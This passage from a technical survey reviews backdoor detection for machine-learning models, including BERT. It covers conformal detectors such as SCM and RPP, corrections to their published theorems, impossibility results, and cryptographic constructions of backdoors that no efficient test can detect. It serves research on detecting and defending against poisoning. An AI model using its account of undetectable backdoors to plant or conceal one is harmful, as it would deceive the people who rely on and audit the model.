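For any attack, the FPR is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean samples. As in Vovk's simplest bound, the square root allows for an unlucky calibration set, so the guarantee applies to the particular set used.

The allowance is again larger than necessary. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 4.3 percentage points, so a defender who wants an FPR of at most 5% can flag only inputs that score above the eighth-highest clean score, which gives an average FPR of about 0.8%. The exact Beta calculation would give the same guarantee with a threshold at the 39th-highest score, so the detector would catch more attacks.

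### The best possible score, and a substitute

Xian and colleagues study detection in a simplified case. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The model is a linear classifier with two classes, and the trigger adds a fixed vector γ of known length to the input. They prove that only one trigger of that length fits a given backdoored classifier, so the defender can work out the trigger from the model.

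The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the score with the highest TPR at any chosen FPR. For an input z, this score increases with

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ).

The first term is the squared distance of z from the average clean input, and the second is its squared distance from the average triggered input. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which account for the natural spread of the data. Multiplying out leaves 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z minus a constant, so the best detector uses only how far z lies along one direction, which depends on the trigger.

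Even this detector can miss most triggered inputs. Its true positive rate at a false positive rate of α is Φ(m + Φ⁻¹(α)), where m = √(γᵀΣ⁻¹γ) is the trigger's length on the same scale. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detects 91% of triggered inputs if m = 3, but only 26% if m = 1.

Real defenders know neither the clean distribution nor the trigger, so Xian and colleagues propose a score called Shrunk-Covariance Mahalanobis (SCM), which measures how far an input's last-layer activations lie from the clean average. They estimate the average and the covariance matrix from the clean samples, then blend the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix because the plain estimate is numerically unstable with hundreds of features.

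The optimality proof doesn't apply to SCM. SCM keeps only the first of the two distances, so it no longer uses the trigger's direction. It can flag unusual but harmless inputs, and it can miss a trigger that leaves the activations close to the clean average.

As defined in the paper's main text, SCM also uses the same clean samples to estimate the average and covariance in its score and to set the threshold. Those samples lie closer to their own average than new clean inputs do, so the threshold comes out too low, a problem the main text doesn't discuss. With 1,000 normally distributed samples and the 512 features of a typical ResNet-18 network, new clean inputs would average about twice the score of the calibration samples without blending. Blending reduces the difference. A defender can avoid the problem by estimating the average and covariance from half of the clean samples and setting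 the threshold with the other half.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the average FPR over ten runs stayed close to the chosen α. This suggests that the effect was small there, though an average can't show how often the FPR from a single calibration set exceeds the bound.

SCM was good at ranking triggered inputs above clean ones. Against ten attacks, its AUC was between 0.92 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.71 and 0.99 on GTSRB. STRIP, an older detector that blends each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, scored as low as 0.39 and 0.33 on the two datasets. SCM reached 0.93 and 0.99 against WaNet, an attack that the model detector CBD can't detect.

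The lowest AUC, 0.71, was for an attack called TaCT on GTSRB. If clean and triggered scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, that AUC would mean catching only about 19% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 5%, though the bound on false alarms would still hold.

SCM also works on text, since it needs only activations. It did better than STRIP against two attacks on film reviews classified by the language model BERT. Two simpler detectors that also use activations did better than SCM against one of these attacks, SOS.

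### How RPP scores a training sample

*RPP* addresses a defender who wants to clean a training set before training the final model on it. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that the model learns the trigger if there is one. The method then measures how much noise changes the model's predictions on each sample. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives to x, the score is

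ΔP(x) = E‖p(x) − p(x + ε)‖∞,

which is the largest change in any class's probability, averaged over the noise ε. Suppose the model gives a clean image the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a noisy copy 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The largest change is 0.7. If a triggered image goes from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the largest change is only 0.1. Low scores are suspicious, because a trigger that works reliably should keep the prediction steady.

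The experiments used three noisy copies per sample, with σ = 0.6 on SVHN and 1.0 on most other datasets. RPP sets its threshold using n = 100 clean calibration images that the preliminary model was not trained on. For α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of their scores, and RPP flags every sample that scores at or below it.

RPP is designed for imbalanced data, where some classes are much larger than others. The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Many older detectors look for unusual groups of samples within a class, and small classes have too few samples for this to work well. On imbalanced handwritten digits, activation clustering detected 61.8% of poisoned samples at ρ = 2 and 0.1% at ρ = 200. RPP scores each sample separately, although the imbalance still affects the model that produces the scores.

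The method is fast. On an A100 graphics card, the preliminary model for balanced CIFAR-10 took 9.6 minutes to train, and scoring took 0.016 seconds per image, or about 13 minutes for all 50,000 images.

### RPP's detection theorem

Theorem 5.1 in *RPP* claims that the method is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if its trigger δ satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

Here p is the target class's probability on the triggered image without noise, p_t is an upper bound on how often noisy copies of the clean image are classified as the target class, and ζ is an upper bound on the triggered image's score. This condition is supposed to cover large triggers, unlike CBD's, which covers small ones.

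The published proof doesn't support the claim. This and the other criticisms of RPP below come from working through its proofs and tables, not from another source.

The proof starts from the same geometry as CBD's. If noisy copies of the clean image get the target class with probability at most p_t, noisy copies of the triggered image get it with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ‖δ‖/σ). Noise therefore lowers the target class's probability by at least the difference between p and this value. The score is the largest change in any class, so

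ΔP(x + δ) ≥ p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ‖δ‖/σ).

If the score is also at most ζ, then the right-hand side is at most ζ too, and rearranging gives the condition on ‖δ‖.

This shows that a triggered sample with a low score must have a large trigger. RPP detects samples with low scores, so a large trigger is necessary for detection, but the proof doesn't show that it is sufficient. That would require an upper bound on the score, and the proof gives only a lower bound. With ζ set to the alarm threshold, the proof shows that a sample whose trigger is below the size limit scores above the threshold, so RPP would miss it.

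A large but fragile trigger is a counterexample to the theorem as *RPP* applies it. Suppose σ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, p = 0.99 and p_t = 0.01. A trigger of size 3 then meets the condition because it exceeds the size limit of 2.30. If noise destroys the trigger, the target class's probability drops from 0.99 to 0. The score is about 0.99, so RPP doesn't flag the sample.

The choice of ζ is also circular. *RPP*'s certification algorithm sets ζ equal to the alarm threshold because the defender can't compute the bound directly. But ζ is by definition an upper bound on the triggered sample's score, so this assumes the score is at or below the threshold, which is the condition for detection. Read this way, the theorem is true, but its size condition adds nothing.

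Corollary 5.2 adds an upper limit on trigger size, σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)), which would be 4.65 in the example above. But an attacker can use a larger trigger. The proof mistakenly treats an upper bound on the target class's probability under noise as the probability itself.

It is possible to prove a detection guarantee for RPP, but it depends on the trigger's robustness instead of its size. Let π be the average probability that the model gives the target class on noisy copies of the triggered image. If the model is certain of the target class without noise (p = 1), noise lowers that class's probability by 1 − π on average. No other class can gain more than the target class loses, so the score is exactly 1 − π. Apart from sampling error, RPP then flags the sample whenever

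π ≥ 1 − threshold.

If p is below 1, the score is at most (1 − p) + (1 − π), which also gives a sufficient condition.

Imbalance makes detection harder partly because the trigger has to keep more of the target class's probability under noise. *RPP* reports thresholds of about 0.5 on balanced data, which requires keeping half of that probability, and about 0.001 at ρ = 200, which requires keeping 99.9%.

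### Two bounds that disagree

Under Theorem 5.3 of *RPP*, a clean sample scores at or above the threshold with probability at least 1 + 1/(n + 1) − α. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, that is 96.0%, so the FPR would be at most 4.0%. Theorem 5.4 bounds the FPR by α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% for the same values.

The ranking argument behind conformal p-values shows that Theorem 5.4 is right and Theorem 5.3 is wrong. RPP flags a new clean sample if its score has one of the lowest six of 101 ranks, so the average FPR is 6/101, or 5.9%. The proof of Theorem 5.3 counts one rank too many and then rounds in the wrong direction.

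Theorem 5.4 is also wrong as stated, because it states the bound for every calibration set, while the ranking argument in its proof holds only on average over calibration sets. The proof also gives the distribution of the FPR over calibration sets. For these settings it is Beta(6, 95), as for CBD with 100 shadow models and m = 0, so about 44% of calibration sets give an FPR above 6.0%. The theorem's last part, that the FPR is unlikely to be much above α when n is very large, is correct.

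*RPP* also reports an experiment meant to confirm the bound. It set aside 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, drew a calibration set from them at random, measured the FPR on the rest, and repeated this 300 times. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, it reports 95th percentiles of the FPR between 4.0% and 5.5%. These numbers can't be right as described, because the FPR depends only on how the scores rank, as in the similar test of CBD's bound. Any 1,000 distinct scores would give an average FPR of about 5.9% and a 95th percentile of about 10%. The table may report some other quantity.

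### Why were there so many false alarms?

In the main tests, with α = 0.05 and 100 calibration images, the reported FPRs were far above 6%:

| Dataset | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.2% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | 29.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 11.6% | 24.6% |

The ranges cover different imbalance ratios. An unlucky calibration set can't explain the highest values, because if the theory's assumptions held, the chance that a calibration set gives a false positive rate of 29.6% or more would be less than one in a billion. The clean samples under inspection must therefore have had lower scores than the calibration images.

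One likely cause is a difference in class sizes. *RPP* describes storing a small balanced calibration set and resampling it to match the data under inspection. If the match is poor, imbalance can greatly increase the FPR. With ten classes, nine of them small, and ρ = 200, the largest class makes up 96% of the data. A network trained on such data tends to put noisy images into that class, so its predictions for clean images from the class barely change when noise is added, and those images look poisoned. But only 10% of a balanced calibration set comes from that class. When *RPP* used calibration sets with the same imbalance as the training data, the FPR against BadNets was between 3.0% and 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and between 1.7% and 4.7% on TinyImageNet.

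That can't be the whole explanation, because the FPR was sometimes high on balanced data too. On balanced CIFAR-10, it was 16.2% for an attack called Sleeper Agent and 19.6% for one called Narcissus.

The remaining difference is that the preliminary model was trained on the inspected samples but not on the calibration samples, so the two sets of scores may follow different distributions even if the images come from the same one. A network that has memorised an image may give steadier predictions on noisy copies of it, which would lower the score and cause a false alarm. Memorisation could also raise the score, because a very confident prediction can lose more confidence when noise is added.

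The evidence that memorisation affects the FPR is mixed. In *RPP*'s comparison with other detectors, the FPR for BadNets on balanced CIFAR-10 was 5.9%, exactly what the ranking argument predicts, so memorisation seems to have had little effect there. With three other network architectures, the FPR for the same attack and dataset was between 10.1% and 18.3%. Differences in how much networks memorise could explain this, but *RPP* doesn't test that.

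A defender could remove this difference by adding the calibration images to the preliminary model's training set, so that the model treats all clean images alike. The defender could also split the suspect data in two and score each half with a model trained on the other half. This takes two training runs, and each half has to contain enough poisoned samples for the model trained on it to learn the trigger.

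False alarms do less harm here than in model detection, because the defender only loses some training data. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images (0.3%) are poisoned. With its TPR of 98.5% and FPR of 5.9% for BadNets on balanced CIFAR-10, RPP would remove 148 of the poisoned images and about 2,900 clean ones. With an FPR of 29.6%, it would remove almost 15,000 clean images.

### RPP's detection rates

*RPP* reports "certification" rates of 90.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 for triggers of size 0.8 or more. These are ordinary true positive rates, unlike CBD's certified true positive rate (CTPR).

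As an uncertified detector, RPP caught between 89.0% and 98.8% of poisoned samples across ten attacks on balanced CIFAR-10 data, and several of the 12 detectors in the comparison were about as good. At ρ = 200, its TPR fell to between 41.5% and 83.3%, but it still had the highest TPR of all the detectors on every attack. Its FPR ranged from 3.8% to 23.3% in that setting. The other detectors mostly ran with their recommended settings, without tuning for imbalanced data.

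RPP caught 93.7% of WaNet samples on balanced CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because RPP should miss triggers that noise destroys, and Xiang and colleagues found that low levels of noise stop WaNet from working. However, they tested other datasets and used much lighter noise than RPP does. Under heavy noise, the model's bias towards the target class may keep the prediction steady.

The preliminary model has to learn the backdoor first. At ρ = 200, the true positive rate against BadNets was 72.2% after 20 epochs (passes through the data) and 84.3% after 100.

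*RPP* also tests two attackers who know how the score works. One uses triggers smaller than 0.8 and makes up for this by poisoning more samples, 10% of the data. The other mixes relabelled samples with samples that keep their correct labels. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small triggers, TPR | 99.7 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 46.5 |
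| Small triggers, FPR | 15.9 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| Mixed labels, TPR | 90.0 | 81.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 |
| Mixed labels, FPR | 6.8 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 26.4 |

On balanced data, RPP caught almost all the small triggers, although its theorem was supposed to cover only large ones. At ρ = 200, it missed more than half of them. If the defender removed everything RPP flagged, about 7% of the remaining training samples would still be poisoned, compared with 10% originally, so filtering would probably not have prevented the backdoor.

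*RPP* describes these as representative tests and doesn't claim that the method withstands every adaptive attack. The score depends on the trigger's robustness to noise, which neither attacker mainly targets.

### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a successful attack has to change what a model learns. Its Conformal Separability Test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean.

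In the experiments, a model is trained on each dataset. For a given input, each model assigns every possible label a conformal p-value, which is low if the label fits the input unusually badly. The labels with p-values above a threshold ε form a *prediction set*. If the data are clean, this set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − ε.

They illustrate poisoning with a small magenta square that makes a classifier label military jets as airliners. Suppose a picture of a jet with the square gets these p-values:

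| | Military jet | Airliner | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Model trained on suspect data | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The test takes the smaller p-value for each label and then the largest of these, which is 0.04 here. This is below the threshold of ε = 0.05, so the two prediction sets have no label in common and the test flags the picture.

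Esfandiari and colleagues define an *effective* attack in terms of the same p-values. For some level r, an attack is effective on an input if two things are true of the triggered version:

- On the clean data, the target label has a p-value below r and below that of the correct label.
- On the poisoned data, the target label has a p-value above r, and every other label has a p-value of at most r.

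The target label is then missing from the clean prediction set and is the only label in the poisoned one, so the sets can't overlap. If the defender uses ε = r, the test is certain to flag the input. The proof doesn't limit the attacker's computing power or assume anything about what the trigger looks like.

This guarantee depends heavily on the definition of "effective", because an attack can fool the model without being effective in this sense. If the correct label's p-value on the suspect data were 0.10 instead of 0.04, the model would still favour "airliner", but both prediction sets would contain "military jet" at ε = 0.05, so the test would miss the attack. Raising ε to 0.10 would catch it but weaken the bound on false alarms.

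Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if both datasets are clean, the prediction sets for a clean input fail to overlap with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. The proof multiplies the probabilities that each set includes the right label, which requires these two events to be independent. The events generally aren't independent, because both sets are computed for the same test input. This objection isn't from the paper. A bound of 2ε, or 10%, holds without independence, because the sets can fail to overlap only if at least one of them leaves out the right label.

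Esfandiari and colleagues' lemma describes clean data, so it is more natural to read it as a bound on false alarms, although they present their theory as a bound on missed detections. The lemma doesn't strictly cover clean inputs when the suspect dataset is poisoned, because the dataset and the input then come from different sources.

The test runs in polynomial time. Once the scores are available, it needs only two p-values per label for each input. Esfandiari and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method whose detection guarantee requires solving an NP-complete problem, for which the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

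They tested the detector on 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the models had not seen in training. With 1% of the training data poisoned and ε = 0.05, it missed 1.4% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on GTSRB. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB. An existing detector without such a guarantee had similar error rates.

Weaker attacks were harder to detect. With 0.01% of GTSRB poisoned, the backdoor worked on 87.8% of triggered images, but the test missed 27.5%. If the two measurements used comparable images, some of the images the test missed must have fooled the model. An attack can succeed in this way without being effective as the theorem defines it.

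They also tested *Witches' Brew*, an attack that makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With ε = 0.15, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

Most defenders face a harder problem than the one in these experiments. The suspect dataset was a copy of the clean one with poison added, so comparing the files directly would have found every altered image. The test is more useful when a defender has a trusted older dataset and wants to check new data from the same source. The defender also needs to run the test on inputs that carry the trigger. A poisoned training set contains such inputs, but these experiments tested the models on triggered images they had not been trained on.

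### Guarantees and clean data compared

| | Xian and colleagues | *RPP* | Esfandiari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method inspects | Inputs to a deployed model | Samples in a training set | A dataset, by testing inputs on two models |
| Detection guarantee | None outside the simplified linear case | The published one fails, but one based on robustness to noise is possible | Certain for attacks that are effective at the chosen threshold |
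| Bound on false alarms | α, for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets | α + 1/(n + 1), only on average | 2ε, if both datasets are clean |
| Clean data in the tests | 1,000 samples | 100 samples | A whole training set |

The bound of Xian and colleagues is the most useful for a defender, because it applies to the particular calibration set the defender has, and the model is fixed before anyone scores the clean samples. It requires future clean inputs to resemble the calibration samples. A backdoor detector for a traffic-sign model, if calibrated on summer photographs, may raise many more false alarms in snow.

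RPP needs the fewest clean samples, but its bound is reliable only if the preliminary model behaves the same way on those samples as on the clean samples under inspection. The Conformal Separability Test has the strongest detection guarantee of the three and needs the most clean data. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data the test needs at minimum, and whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any.

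## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch every backdoor?

No detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor unless the attacker or the data is restricted in some way. One reason is statistical and applies even to detectors with unlimited computing power. Another is cryptographic and applies to any detector that has to finish in a reasonable time. Both reasons rest on worst-case theorems, so they don't rule out guarantees like CBD's, which cover only some attacks.

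### Four detectors and a coin toss

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe model detection as a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether a training set of N samples is clean or poisoned. Clean samples are independent draws from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, each sample comes from another distribution P_b with probability γ, and from P₀ otherwise. A sample includes its label, so P_b can describe relabelled images that carry a trigger. A standard algorithm trains a model on the data, and the detector has to guess whether the set was clean or poisoned. Its error is the probability of a wrong guess, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

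They define four types of detector:

| Type | What the detector has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The training data and both distributions, P₀ and P_b |

Each type can do at least as well as the one above it, so any limit on Type 2 also applies to Types 0 and 1. CBD's user is closest to Type 0 but faces a stronger attacker, who controls the whole training process rather than just the data.

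Type 3 is a textbook problem, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test. Even that test has an error of at least

½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If an attacker replaces ten samples on average and the distance is 0.01, the error is at least 45%. No detector can reliably detect poisoned data that is almost identical to clean data, so Pichler and colleagues exclude this case. They require TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β, where β is the overlap they allow.

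### When the backdoor distribution is unknown

Their Theorem 1 covers Type 2 detectors, which know the exact distribution of clean data but not of the attacker's data. Suppose such a detector must have an error of at most α for every pair of clean and attacker distributions that overlap by at most β. If there are infinitely many possible data points and β is above zero, α has to be 0.5. This means every detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean distribution and attack.

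If the number of possible data points is a finite number |X|, the training set must contain at least

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

samples. Take a million possible data points, β = 0.5 and an error of 0.1. Then ln(2α) is −1.609, the square root is 897.1, and the bound comes to 896.3, so the detector needs at least 897 training samples. Extra clean samples don't help, because the detector already knows the clean distribution.

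The proof uses the birthday problem, the puzzle about how many people it takes before two of them share a birthday. Let the clean distribution be uniform over the million points. The attacker secretly picks 500,000 of them at random and draws every poisoned sample from those. To anyone who doesn't know which points the attacker picked, the only clue is that repeats are more common, because there are half as many points to draw from. A few hundred draws will probably contain no repeats, and then the poisoned data looks exactly like clean data.

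A Type 3 detector, which is given the attacker's 500,000 points, needs only three samples. It reports a backdoor if all three are among those points. It always catches a fully poisoned dataset and wrongly flags a clean one with probability 1/8, so its average error across the two cases is 6.25%. Almost all of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing the attack.

The bound doesn't depend on the poisoning rate γ, although a lower rate makes detection harder. In the birthday argument, only repeats among poisoned samples reveal the attack. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, detection would require roughly 90,000 training samples by the same reasoning.

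Pichler and colleagues count every possible combination of pixel values as a data point, so the number of samples a detector needs for images is very large. With β = 0.001 and an error of 0.1, it would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples for images in the CIFAR-10 format, about 10⁹ for a census table called Adult, and about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

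In the hard case of the proof, the attacker's points are ordinary clean data points with their ordinary labels, so a model trained on them need not misclassify anything. This case still counts as a backdoor because Pichler and colleagues define a backdoor by its data distribution alone, without requiring the model to misbehave. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every possible change in the data, but leaves open whether some detector could catch every harmful change.

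They also give a toy example in which the attack does change the classifier. The data form two clusters in a plane, and the detector applies a standard statistical test only to the samples' positions along one line. An attacker who knows the line can alter and relabel half of 150 samples without changing how the data are distributed along it. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test misses the attack, with a p-value of 0.24. A detector that used both dimensions would probably have caught it, so the example mainly shows the danger of publishing a detector that ignores part of the data.

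Detection becomes possible when clean and poisoned data never overlap (β = 0). Given the set of data points that can occur in clean data, a detector only has to check whether the training set contains any others. It fails only if none of the N training samples is poisoned, which has probability (1 − γ)ᴺ, where γ is the poisoning rate. With 1,000 samples and a poisoning rate of 1%, that is about 0.004%.

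Many real attacks fall into this category in principle. For example, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" never occurs in correctly labelled data. But to use this fact, a detector would have to know the right label for every image, and a defender with that knowledge wouldn't need the suspect model.

Detection is also possible if there are few possible data points. Theorem 2 in the paper guarantees a Type 2 detector with error below α whenever

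α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

The detector compares how often each data point occurs with how often it should. With ten possible points, β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a fully poisoned dataset, about 1,060 samples are enough. With a million possible points, this theorem guarantees that 34 trillion samples are enough, while Theorem 1 shows only that at least 897 are needed. The true number lies between the two and is probably far below 34 trillion.

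### Clean samples instead of a known distribution

Real defenders have clean samples but don't know the clean distribution. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of recognising data that comes from a different source than the known samples. The task is "learnable" for a set of distributions if a single algorithm approaches the best possible error on all of them as its number of clean samples grows. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with the training data and enough clean samples can get arbitrarily close to the error of one that knows both distributions if and only if the task is learnable for the distributions in question.

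This result compares Types 1 to 3, all of which have the training data, so it gives no such assurance to someone who has only the finished model. The impossibility result, however, extends to sample detection. With infinitely many possible data points, a detector that inspects a single input can't reliably beat a fixed guess either.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that looking for a universal detector is futile and that every detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. They also criticize almost all published defences for being tested only on backdoored models and presented without a false positive rate. Neither criticism applies to CBD.

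### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the statistical theorem, the attacker chooses an attack to suit the detector. Cryptography gives a stronger kind of result, in which one method of attack defeats every efficient detector.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier's decision changes. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

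Their first theorem covers detectors that can only query the model. It assumes, as much of cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier produced by any training procedure. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, so testing accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor. Seeing some altered inputs also doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

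The result from Goldwasser and colleagues applies to CBD, which scores a suspect model using only its predictions. They didn't try to hide the backdoor from a defender who examines the network's weights, so the result doesn't cover that case.

Their second theorem does cover that defender, but for a much narrower class of models called random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions. The training algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as much of the newest cryptography assumes, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data.

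In this case, the same small change flips the classifier's decision on any input. For an input of d numbers, the size of the change is about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. Naturally occurring adversarial examples involve a change of about √d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55 and d^0.1 is about 2, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common building block of modern networks. That result assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

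They describe these white-box results as a proof of concept, since developers normally train all the layers of a network. It is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks of any depth, trained by any method, provided the developer *obfuscates* every model before release, including those without backdoors. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets.

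Their theorem assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. If two programs are similar in size and behave identically, this kind of obfuscation ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An attacker with the key can slightly change any input to get whichever label they want. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

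Kalavasis and colleagues call their results purely theoretical. Known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. A buyer can also refuse obfuscated models. The theorem doesn't show that a backdoor can hide in an ordinary network whose weights are open to inspection.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove both the obfuscation and the limit on the detector's computing power. Their theorem covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

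- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes never become very large ones, and large changes never become very small ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

They prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, with all weights included, is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. No detector, however powerful, can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than this distance. If the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold (m/n = 1/100), the distance is about 0.1 before constants and logarithms. They also describe an efficient test that achieves a gap of about that size, so the bound is close to the best possible.

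This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. With the key, the backdoor's owner can take any input and produce a different one whose output is unusually close to the original's. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody else can find such pairs efficiently, but this proof assumes that *learning with errors*, a standard lattice problem, is hard.

This is the opposite of a normal backdoor, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. It could still do harm, for example by producing false positives or false negatives in a sensitive system. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which the key proves who trained the model.

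One criticism of the cosine-network result of Goldwasser and colleagues is that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples in those networks at least as strong as the ones the backdoor provides. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner little that other attackers couldn't get from an honestly trained model.

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claimed in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that backdoors in common types of pretrained image classifiers can be guaranteed to evade efficient white-box detectors.

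### Defending without detecting

A user can try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a way to do this with a form of randomized smoothing. They prove that the smoothed model gives almost the same answer to any two inputs closer together than a chosen distance, whatever the attacker did to the original model. The smoothed model also stays about as accurate as the original if the true answers vary smoothly from input to input.

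The user has to know roughly how large a trigger can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to stop that trigger may make the model useless.

Another option is to have the company prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. For the random-feature networks, this isn't enough, because the attacker only needs to tamper with the random numbers used in training. The proof would have to cover those numbers too, or the user would have to supply them.

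### A game in which the defender can win

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, looked for limits on the attacker that would make detection possible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which the defender judges one input at a time. The models are functions from inputs to 0 or 1, and all of them belong to a known class F. The game has four steps:

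1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

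The defender has a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two nearly identical functions and use an input on which the functions differ as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could not tell which one was backdoored. Christiano and colleagues show that even with a random trigger x*, the defender can be reduced to guessing if the attacker chooses the original function f after seeing x*.

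The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning as

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and can be reduced to guessing if ε is large enough compared with it.

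To win, the defender trains many new models on the suspect's outputs, takes their majority vote on the given input, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the suspect's output. Each new model is trained on fewer than about 1/(5ε) random inputs, so the chance that its training set includes an input on which f and f* differ is at most one in five. Most of the new models are therefore trained only on outputs that match the original function f, even when the suspect is f*.

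With enough votes, the proof gives a winning probability of at least about 1 − 15 · VC(F) · ε. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, this bound is 98.5%. For a neural network, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters. With ten million parameters, guaranteeing a 90% winning probability requires functions that differ on fewer than one input in 1.5 billion. The real requirement may be less strict, because neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests.

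In the proof, the attacker exploits the flexibility of F. Suppose F can label d inputs in every possible way, those inputs are all equally likely, and f is a random labelling of them. Changing the label of one input produces another random labelling, which looks no more suspicious than the original. The attacker can do this whenever ε is at least 1/d.

### When the defender has limited time

The best learning method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples. They also show that the reverse doesn't hold in general by constructing a class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, though this second proof gives every program access to an idealised source of random answers.

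Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests applied to the given input and flag the input if there are too many.

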